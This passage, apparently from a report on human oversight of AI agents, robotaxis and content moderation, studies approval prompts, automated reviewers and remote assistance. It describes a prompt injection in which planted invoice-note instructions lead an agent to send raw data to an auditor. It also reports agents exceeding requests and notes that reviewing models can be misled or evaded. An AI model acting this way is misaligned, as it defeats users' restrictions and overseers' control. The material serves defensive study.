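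Approving a plan also leaves a lot undecided. In the experiment in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users could edit an agent's plan before the agent carried it out, but the agent filled in the details itself when it turned each step into an action. A user who approves the step "send the totals to the auditor" has not seen the file that the agent will attach.

An agent therefore still needs to ask before some individual actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes one way to choose those actions, in a system where coding agents help scientists run large computations. The agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, and before submitting any computation. The rule about other folders exists because some files there control what the agent may do, and an agent that could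 edit them without asking might remove later prompts.

The developers whom Salerno and colleagues studied also care whether they can undo an action and work out afterwards what happened. A rule can handle much of that. They care too whether the action matches what they wanted, which is harder to write into a rule because it depends on the request. For example, a rule can require approval for every deletion, but telling whether a particular deletion was part of the job requires knowing the task.

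### What to show

An approval prompt can cover the action that needs review and still omit the reason to refuse it. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains planted instructions, which lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the user has approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. To see the problem, the user has to trace the file back to the raw invoice rows and recognize that sending them would break the original restriction.

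To find out what helps, researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each person decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
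| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last prompt quoted the user's restriction. A plain statement directly above the buttons said that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. The statement linked to the logged steps it was based on. It did not call the action a violation, so the person still had to judge whether it was one.

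Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. The benefit of organising them is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last prompt led to 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals than the log, but the interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so there may be no difference. People decided about five seconds faster with the last prompt. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each prompt.

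These volunteers saw a harmful request every other time, which a real user never would. The fullest prompt takes about 17 seconds longer than the barest one, whether or not the request is harmful. If its advantage carried over unchanged to ordinary work and one request in 1,000 were harmful, reviewers would spend about 15 extra hours for each additional harmful request they stopped. At one in 50, they would spend about 46 extra minutes. A detailed prompt is therefore worth the extra time mainly where approval requests are rare.

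The statement also has to be correct. The researchers ensured this in the experiment, but a real product would need software that traces where every file came from. Hossain and colleagues built such a monitor, and in a separate test it flagged 107 of 120 violations, reported six as unknown and missed seven. A reassuring but wrong statement could cause the automation bias it is meant to prevent, so the links to the evidence matter. The experiment did not test whether people would follow those links and catch a false statement.

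### Making people think before they answer

*Cognitive forcing* designs make people reason about a decision before they can complete it. In the best-known form, people have to commit to their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer. According to research summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing methods reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task without it.

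Forcing doesn't always work either. Three forcing methods failed to reduce bias in a study of 373 people who made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. They did especially little for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Asking users to make their own plan first is awkward with an agent, because they delegated the planning to avoid doing it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested questions that people answered after seeing the AI's plan. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a plausible error, such as a missing step. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and others did both or neither.

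The questions about assumptions were the most effective at stopping people from accepting flawed plans, and they did not add to mental load. Asking both sets of questions was no better, and may have been worse. Yet participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so a company that asked its users to choose between the two designs would probably pick the weaker one. Ghosh and colleagues also describe earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people often found the methods that reduced overreliance most frustrating to use, so users who can switch prompts off may well start with the most effective ones.

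An approval step could still use the original form for a narrow question, such as asking the user to name the intended recipient before showing the agent's choice. A mismatch would then be obvious, and the user would not have to plan the whole task.

### Accepting finished work

Many users skip the intermediate decisions and approve only the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. Their 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed a set of automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a defect. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

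Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result. They missed the other 43, and after 34 of those misses (79%) they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. An organisation would therefore learn little about which approvals to worry about by asking reviewers how confident they are.

They spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. This doesn't prove that an extra five minutes would have saved the rest, because someone who finds a defect then needs time to repair it. Still, the researchers traced what people did in each case, and the failures were seldom due to doing nothing:

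| What happened | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Of these, produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Of these, recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Of these, fixed the defect | 26 |

People resolved the other two defects by less typical routes, one of them by reading and editing the code.

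One task shows why a general check is not enough. The agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work did not necessarily expose the error, and a sensible test with a cancelled charge would have passed. But someone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the error, because the code would have returned the full charge instead of a zero balance.

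More experienced programmers resolved more of the silent defects (17% for beginners and 57% for advanced programmers), although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a company shouldn't assume that the people who use agents most are its best reviewers.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came directly after a task with a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Only six people had the second sequence, so the drop could be much smaller than it looks. The share of silent defects resolved also rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier code performed. They did not check more often, but more of them recognised the defect.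 Practice may explain part of this, but the improvement is still a reason to tell reviewers what they missed. An organisation can do this by planting known errors in the work they review.

Designers should state what the automatic checks leave out. The message "All checks passed" encourages people to accept the code, while "The checks did not test refunds" would point them to the test they need to run.

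### How often to ask

If attention runs out, asking about more actions can let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. A software guard scores the risk of each action an agent proposes. It lets the low-scoring actions run and sends the others to a person, whose chance of judging a dangerous one correctly falls as the requests add up:

**r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))**

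Here n is the number of requests the reviewer has already reviewed, and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%.

If the guard sends the reviewer too few actions, dangerous ones run unseen, but if it sends too many, the reviewer gets tired and approves dangerous ones. In the simulation, with a capacity of 25, the safest setting sends 64% of actions to the reviewer, and 42% of dangerous actions still get through. Sending every action raises that to 57%. With a capacity of 50, the safest setting sends 72% of actions to the reviewer.

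Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and the result follows from that assumption. It also depends on the guard spotting danger better than chance. If the guard chose actions at random, asking about everything would be safest in this model, because even an exhausted reviewer catches some dangerous actions. The percentages are no guide to a real setting either, since about two-thirds of the simulated actions deserved review. The model does show that an organisation can't assume asking more questions is safer.

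Asking less often does not guarantee better answers, though. In another part of Yan's experiment with non-programmers, an AI model let 8 of the assistant's 18 actions run and sent the other 10 to the person. This selection was nearly ideal, because the ten included all seven actions that went beyond the user's request. Yet the 44 people in this group blocked only 53.9% of those seven, compared with 59.6% in the group asked about all 18 actions. Fatigue was probably not much of a problem to begin with, since the session had at most 18 prompts in 11 minutes. Fewer prompts also don't address why these people approved the extra actions, which was that the actions seemed useful or harmless.

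The timing of questions matters as well as their number. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes ten steps without error only about 35% of the time, and a mistake at step two can spoil the other eight. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated where to put checkpoints to minimise the total expected time, including the time to check, find a mistake and redo the later work. They then compared these checkpoints with a single check at the end, in a study with 48 people and simulated tasks of 8 to 16 steps.

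The checkpoints cut the average time per task by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Each check took 38% less time because there were fewer steps to review. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and close to nothing when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the checkpoints made the task slightly longer.

This method minimises time on the assumption that the agent can redo anything it gets wrong. That assumption suits tasks like filling a shopping cart or editing an image. Making a payment or sending an email needs its own approval immediately beforehand, regardless of when the next checkpoint is scheduled.

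### What to leave to rules

If a harmful action is impossible, nobody has to be asked to approve it, and the block still works when reviewers are tired. A *sandbox* is a restricted area in which an agent can work without being able to affect anything outside. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent Codex starts with network access off, and the computer's operating system typically confines it to the current working folder. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* reports that, for its own staff, the company adds a list of network destinations that the agent may or may not contact and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

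Rules save attention only if they settle decisions in advance. The people in Yan's experiment who wrote their own rules mostly chose "ask", even for private information, where "never" would have blocked every excessive action and no useful one. Only 10 of 35 chose "never" for private information. Choosing "ask" was understandable because participants did not know what would come up that day, but it left most of the decisions for later.

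Yan suggests narrower rules based on the user's earlier decisions. If a user repeatedly approves messages to one colleague, the system could offer to allow messages to that colleague and keep asking about new recipients. For actions that users can reverse, a short countdown with a cancel button could replace the approval request. In Baum and Laux's terms, the countdown turns a gate into a switch, so it protects users only if they are watching.

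Between fixed rules and human approval, companies now put a second AI model. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative count from OpenAI's internal use of 10,000 agent actions:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 went beyond it, each of which would otherwise have interrupted a person.
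- The reviewing model approved 713 of those and denied seven.
- After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after three it stopped and asked the user.

The reviewing model caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving commands, and warn that an agent hiding its aims could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewing model does not check.

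Claude Code's auto mode divides the work in a similar way. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without review. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can later inspect and reverse. A classifier reviews the rest. When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

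In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The user is best placed to correct that mistake, since they know what they meant. But the classifier approves these actions, so the user never sees them.

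This limits what a human fallback can do. When a person reviews only the actions that the software has blocked, q is zero for every harmful action it wrongly approved. The person can correct a wrong block, but can also mistakenly release an action that was rightly blocked. Anthropic guards against that mistake with "hard denies", a category that includes sending secrets outside the organisation. The classifier never approves these, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

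A better division would also send people the cases that the software lacks the evidence to decide, as Hossain and colleagues propose for their monitor. When the monitor automatically blocked these cases along with violations, one agent carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs instead of 52. But the agent also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks, and far fewer when part of the activity record was missing. A person who received the undecided cases, with a note of what was missing, could allow much of that work to go ahead.

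### Whether rules and automated reviewers are human oversight

An automated reviewer may prevent more harm than a person clicking through prompts, as it did in Anthropic's test with 1,053 people. That makes it a good safeguard, but no human has reviewed the actions it approves, so the phrase "without synchronous human oversight" in OpenAI's title is accurate.

People can still oversee the arrangement through what Baum and Laux call anticipatory involvement, as long as they keep checking the results and revising the limits they set. A security team meets that standard if it reads the denials, samples the approvals and tightens the rules after a near miss. The team affects every action, though it has little influence over any single one.

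A user who turns on auto mode and never opens the settings does not meet this requirement, because the vendor has set the limits, and its engineers don't know which of the user's servers holds live customer data. By default, Anthropic's classifier treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted. Users can describe what else belongs to them and add actions to block. Unless someone does this, no human has set limits suited to that workplace.

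A company with such a team can fairly say that people set and revise the limits on its agents, but adding that people approve what the agents do would be misleading. In OpenAI's example, the agent sent its user 3 of every 10,000 actions for approval.

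## Answering when the system asks for help

If an agent refers only three of every 10,000 actions to its user, the user's influence depends heavily on which three. In exception handling, the system or a rule chooses them. The user may have the time, expertise and information to judge every case that arrives but still have no influence over the others.

### From doubt to answer

Most arrangements follow the same steps:

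1. The software reaches a case it can't settle, because its confidence is low or because a rule reserves such cases for a person.
2. It stops, slows down or continues with something safe.
3. It sends a question, along with material such as live video or the text of a post.
4. A person answers.
5. The software acts on the answer or rejects it.

The details of the arrangement affect how much the person matters. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles how their remote staff work. Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that its driverless trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, when a question goes unanswered. May Mobility's vehicles can propose a manoeuvre outside their pre-approved behaviour for a remote worker to approve, which is close to an approval gate.

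After a Waymo robotaxi sends a request for help, it keeps working on the problem while it waits for a reply. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before a person replies. People therefore make far fewer decisions than the cars send requests.

### Confident errors

A system that asks for help only when it is uncertain will not ask about errors it makes confidently. This limits every arrangement of this kind, including AI agents that stop to ask for clarification, however good the people answering are.

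Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and makes 145 errors. **These numbers are invented.**

| The software's confidence | Cases | Errors | Cases a person must read to find one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 60 | About 3 |
| Medium | 800 | 40 | 20 |
| High | 9,000 | 45 | 200 |

If the software sends only the low-confidence cases, a person who never makes a mistake can correct 60 of the 145 errors, or 41%. Sending the medium-confidence cases as well raises this to 69% but requires five times as much reading. The other 45 errors stay uncorrected unless somebody reads the remaining 9,000 cases.

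The software could make those 45 errors without being overconfident, because a system that is right 99.5% of the time when its confidence is 99.5% would still make 45 errors in 9,000 such cases. Overconfidence makes the problem worse, and the person answering questions can't detect it. If an update adds 90 errors of a new kind, all with high confidence, the total rises from 145 to 235 while the queue stays the same.

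### Waymo's remote assistance

Waymo runs robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. A worker answers a request from one car, usually within seconds, and then returns to a pool to wait for the next request. The workers do not watch the cars continuously. For the simplest requests, they check whether a car is occupied or clean, and for harder ones they suggest a path around an obstacle. The car can use or reject the advice.

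That is one worker for about 43 cars, so nobody watches over a passenger's whole trip. The fleet gave more than 400,000 rides a week, and even if all 70 people had worked nonstop, they would have averaged less than two minutes per ride.

Waymo says that its cars also send questions in ambiguous situations where they could confidently proceed. This should catch some errors that would be missed if the cars asked only when their confidence was low, although the software must still classify the situation as ambiguous. A worker also cannot help with a hazard that leaves only a second or two. One Waymo car in Santa Monica braked from 17 mph but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the remote worker called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

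Waymo tests workers before certifying them for each type of request, and workers who make a mistake lose their certification until they retrain. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found in 2025 that the programme followed the industry's best practice. But Waymo's letter contains no figure for how often workers answer wrongly. The company measures their performance by correctness and handling time, and timing them could discourage them from looking twice at an unclear picture.

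### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

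Four other vehicles passed the bus before a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. There was no crash.

The car had stopped correctly and sent the right case to a person in time. The person had real influence, because the stationary car drove on after the answer, and this made the outcome worse. The car might have driven on anyway. Waymo had already updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses, but in November 2026 regulators began investigating whether the fix had worked, as International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported.

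The NTSB has not published a probable cause, and nothing it has released since March explains why the worker answered "No". It has also begun investigating a similar incident from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

The wording of the question may have contributed. It combines two questions, so a worker could answer "No" either because the vehicle was not a school bus or because its signals were off. The version the NTSB quotes also does not mention that the car will drive past the bus if the answer is "No". In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved far fewer harmful requests when the prompt showed the evidence and the consequence instead of a short description. The worker may also have seen the four vehicles drive past and concluded that the signals were off.

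Waiting for a bus whose signals were off would have delayed traffic for a minute or so, while passing a bus whose signals were on could have killed a child. A safer rule would let one worker keep the car stopped, but would require further confirmation before it moves, such as a second worker's agreement or a clear view of the bus folding in its stop arms.

### What the companies would not disclose

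Senator Edward J. Markey's office published the results of the inquiry in *Remote Back Seat Operators* at the end of March 2026. According to the report, all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene to help their vehicles.

Waymo argued, fairly, that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since the cars settle most requests themselves. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan, which directly measures influence. Waymo withheld that figure too, calling it a trade secret, and declined to provide records of incidents in which remote assistance played a part. Asked about such incidents, Aurora repeated that its specialists only give advice. That doesn't rule out a role in an incident, because the worker in Austin also only gave advice.

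Every company also assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon" guidance that presents a safety risk. Markey's office concluded that the Austin case casts doubt on this assurance. One case cannot show how often cars follow bad advice, but it does show a weakness in the safeguard. A car can reject advice that conflicts with what it detects, but this protection is weakest on the questions for which the car most needs human help. In Waymo's own example of the safeguard, a car delayed taking a suggested route because its sensors had detected a cyclist about to enter it. In Austin, the car had requested human help with the signals themselves, so it probably had little basis for rejecting the answer.

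Another question in the report is whether the worker in the Austin case held a US driver's licence. About half of Waymo's remote assistance workers are in the Philippines and need only a local licence, but this worker was in Michigan, so the mistake was probably not due to the lack of a US licence.

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Judging the assistant's part would require knowing how often the assistant's answers changed what the car did and how often those answers were wrong. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Senator Markey has urged federal safety officials to investigate and plans legislation that would include reporting requirements.

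### Moderation queues

Social networks use exception handling on a much larger scale. A classifier scores each post by its estimated chance of breaking a rule. A network might automatically remove posts that score above 0.95, leave up those below 0.60 and send the rest to human reviewers. Raising the upper threshold sends more posts to reviewers and removes fewer automatically. Raising the lower one gives reviewers less work but leaves up more posts that break the rules.

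Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed its thresholds in early 2025, after estimating that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes turning off some inaccurate systems, requiring more confidence before automatic removal and, in some cases, adding layers of review. Meta reports that mistakes in the United States fell by half. The share of views that went to rule-breaking posts stayed about the same for most kinds of violation, but rose slightly for bullying and graphic violence.

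Meta also began using language models to remove posts from the review queue when the models were highly confident that nothing was wrong. Violations are then more common in the queue, and people catch a larger share of violations when they see them often. But a post that the models wrongly clear no longer reaches a reviewer through the queue. People can still find some of these errors if a user who sees the post objects to it and reports it.

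Meta's integrity reports do not state how long a reviewer has for each post or whether the reviewer sees the system's decision first. A longer queue leaves less time for each post. A reviewer who had to clear 800 posts in an eight-hour shift would have 36 seconds for each, which may be enough for an obvious scam but not for a long video in regional slang.

Direct evidence about how labels affect moderators is scarce, but in the mammogram experiment described earlier, wrong suggestions made even very experienced radiologists much less accurate. A moderator who sees "hate speech" above a post before reading it is in a similar position. The queue also contains the posts the classifier was least sure about, so reviewers would see its least reliable labels. A network can avoid this by hiding the label until the reviewer has decided.

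### Meta's change in 2026

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would hand much more of this work to advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors for content enforcement. It said it would deploy each system only after that system had consistently outperformed existing methods. Language models had already replaced about half of human review requests in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta reportedly wants to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026.

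In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta commits to having people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and inform law enforcement when the law requires it. People also write the policies, train the models and measure their performance.

These decisions are reserved according to what is at stake rather than the model's confidence score, which partly avoids the problem of high-confidence errors. If a model wrongly disables an account with a high confidence score, the case can still reach a person when the owner appeals. Meta makes no such promise about appeals over a single post.

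The case for the change is that the models may be better at the job. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta as saying that, in its latest tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more actual violations. If that holds in practice, giving people less influence over individual posts would improve the outcome.

Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that break no rule. Some of the remaining teams have half their former staff, and users find it harder to get a mistake corrected. These accounts cannot establish an error rate, and Meta has a financial stake in its own test results because it expects to save billions a year, according to the Financial Times. The accounts and the tests may still both be accurate, because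 the models can improve on average across all posts while doing much worse in one language.

Meta's published figures are averages too. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026. The company credits language models with reducing the share of Facebook views that were of nudity and sexual activity from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%.

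Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. As people decide fewer cases, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to correct the models with. That could be a problem when slang changes or a conflict gives an ordinary phrase a new meaning.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, welcomed the change with reservations. Writing as the board's co-chairs in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues say that better models could reduce wrongful removals, improve moderation in neglected languages and spare reviewers from some of the worst material. They also warn that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They want regular audits of how the models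 perform in practice, publication of Meta's test results, and independent oversight whether people or machines do the moderating.

### Thresholds, questions and samples

Whoever sets the threshold for asking for help has more influence than anyone who answers the questions. A reviewer can change the outcome for one post at a time, while an engineer who moves the threshold changes whether thousands of posts reach a reviewer. If a company sets the threshold to fit the number of reviewers it wants to employ, its budget determines which errors they never see.

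The earlier formula for when a check is worth making, p × d × L > k, suggests a better way to set it. The software should send a case to a person when

**p > k / (d × L)**

Here p is the chance that the software is wrong about this particular case. As before, k is the cost of the check, d the chance of recognising an error and L the loss avoided. Suppose a reviewer recognises 80% of errors. If L is ten times k, the software should send the reviewer every case where p is above 12.5%. If L is 1,000 times k, it should send every case where p is above 0.125%. Because errors about spam and threats of violence lead to different losses, a single threshold would be wrong for at least one of them.

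The system's question determines what the person can judge. The worker in Austin supplied one fact, and the software decided what to do with it. In Baum and Laux's terms, such a worker is closer to a working part of the system than to an overseer. The role would be closer to oversight if the worker could see what the car planned to do and tell it to stay where it was. The worker should also be able to answer "I can't tell", and the car should then wait.

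Even with a sensible threshold and a clear question, the system does not flag its confident errors, so somebody also has to review unflagged cases. In the invented example, a random sample of 600 of the 9,000 high-confidence cases would contain three errors on average. After the faulty update it would contain nine, although the queue had not changed. Reviewing the sample corrects very few errors, but it shows the organisation that the threshold or the model needs to change.

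Meta samples posts to estimate *prevalence*, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. The result depends partly on who labels the sample. When measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose in late 2025, Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and review procedures. It announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was also starting to use AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models enforce the rules and label the sample, they may miss the same posts, and measured prevalence could stay low while users see more harmful content. To find the posts that both models miss, people would have to label part of the sample without seeing the model's labels.

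## Operating the system from a distance

A teleoperator drives the car, whereas the worker in Austin who misjudged the school bus could only answer a question. Teleoperation gives a person more direct control over what happens next than any other form of involvement, but the teleoperator sees only what the cameras or the screen show, with a slight delay.

### Driving and advising

SAE International, an engineering society that sets vehicle standards, distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, gives SAE's definition, in which a remote driver performs part or all of the driving task in real time. That task includes steering, braking, accelerating, and watching for and responding to hazards. The remote driver can overrule the automated system. In remote assistance, as the British standards body BSI (2023) defines it,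 a person elsewhere gives information or advice when an event calls for it, and the automated system does all the driving.

SAE (2021) illustrates the difference with a passing manoeuvre. In remote driving, a remote person drives the car through the manoeuvre, whereas in remote assistance they send instructions that the car carries out by itself. The car may follow the same path either way, but a remote driver has to notice a cyclist in that path, while under remote assistance the car has to.

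Advice can include part of the driving. SAE lists classifying objects as an example of assistance, but *Taxonomy on Remote Human Input Systems* (2021) points out that recognising objects is part of the driving task under SAE's own definitions. The worker in Austin was doing this, so the car relied on an adviser for a judgement that a driver normally makes.

BSI's definition of remote driving also covers someone who monitors the road from afar, ready to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention. Under this definition, a person who watches one car's video with a finger on a brake button would be driving it, even if they never press the button.

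### Tesla's remote drivers

Of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned, only Tesla lets remote staff drive its cars. Tesla described this as "the final escalation maneuver" after staff have tried everything else, in a reply quoted in Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*. According to TechSpot's *Tesla admits remote humans can sometimes take control*, operators can take control only at 2 mph or less, or at up to 10 mph if the driving software grants them direct access. The software therefore helps determine how much control the human gets.

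By November 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes to NHTSA in which a remote operator was driving:

| When and where | What the operator was doing | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Moving a car that would not proceed | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | Helping with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Getting a car out of a dead-end road | A hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
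| August 2026, Dallas | Moving a car from between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | Driving through an alley | A dumpster | About 1 mph |

The January and May entries come from NHTSA's record, as reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* quotes Tesla's account of the July crash, and Lambert's *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (2026) describes the two in August. None of the cars carried passengers. An employee aboard as a safety monitor had minor injuries in the July crash, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*.

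Remote takeovers that go well don't produce crash reports, so Lambert's observation that every takeover in Tesla's reports ended in a collision would hold for any company. NHTSA, which publishes the data on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page, warns there that it has not adjusted the counts for how many vehicles a company runs or how far they drive. Tesla refused to tell Markey how often its staff intervene. Five crashes would mean that 5% of takeovers failed if staff have taken over 100 times, but 0.05% if they have taken over 10,000 times.

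The reports do support a weaker comparison. In the newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025. Remote operators were driving in five of them, or about 12%. They are very unlikely to have driven 12% of the distance, because they take over only as a last resort and drive at no more than 10 mph. Crashes per mile were therefore probably much more frequent under remote control. But operators were driving some of the hardest stretches. In four of the five cases, the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself, so the software might have done no better.

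A search of NHTSA's data for remote operators will miss two of the five crashes. In the January record, for example, Tesla entered "None" as the operator type, and a teleoperator appears only in the written account. Tesla also listed its automated system as engaged in all five crashes.

All five cars hit stationary objects, and at least three of the cars were stopped when the operator took over. Those operators should have had time to look around first. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had nearly complete causal power but apparently lacked epistemic access. Someone standing beside the SUV in Dallas could have seen the gap, but the remote operator had to judge it from a screen.

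### What delay does to a remote driver

*Latency* is the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote person. A car moving at speed v covers a distance of v × t during a delay of t:

| Delay | Distance at 10 mph | Distance at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 150 milliseconds | 0.7 metres | 2.3 metres |
| 250 milliseconds | 1.1 metres | 3.9 metres |
| 500 milliseconds | 2.2 metres | 7.8 metres |

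The picture takes time to reach a remote driver and their command takes time to travel back, on top of their own reaction time. If they need one second to react, a car at 35 mph travels nearly 16 metres before they do, and a total transmission delay of 500 milliseconds adds another 7.8 metres, which is a good reason for a low speed limit.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published the figures that the companies provided. Most are for one direction only:

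| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | Not reported |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 ms | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |

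Delay matters more for Tesla than for the other companies in the table. Tesla's remote staff may drive the car, while the other companies' cars keep monitoring the road as a person considers the question. Tesla gave no figure for its delay, but delay probably doesn't explain its lowest-speed crashes. At 0.4 mph, a car moves less than five centimetres in 250 milliseconds, so the operator in Dallas more likely misjudged the gap.

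Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) points to a similar figure. People steered a mobile robot, and both their speed and accuracy first became significantly worse between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The published statistics imply only ten participants, and accuracy declined progressively as the delay grew, so the threshold may partly reflect which delays the researchers tested and how small a change they could detect.

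Delay makes steering worse because each correction arrives late. The driver sees the car drifting left and steers right, but by the time the command takes effect the car has drifted further. The driver then steers harder, and the car swings too far the other way. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) describes a simulation in which an automatic controller had to keep a car in its lane. The car deviated more when the researchers delayed the video, and the steering became still less stable when they also delayed the commands. Since the controller could not get tired or distracted, delay alone caused the problem.

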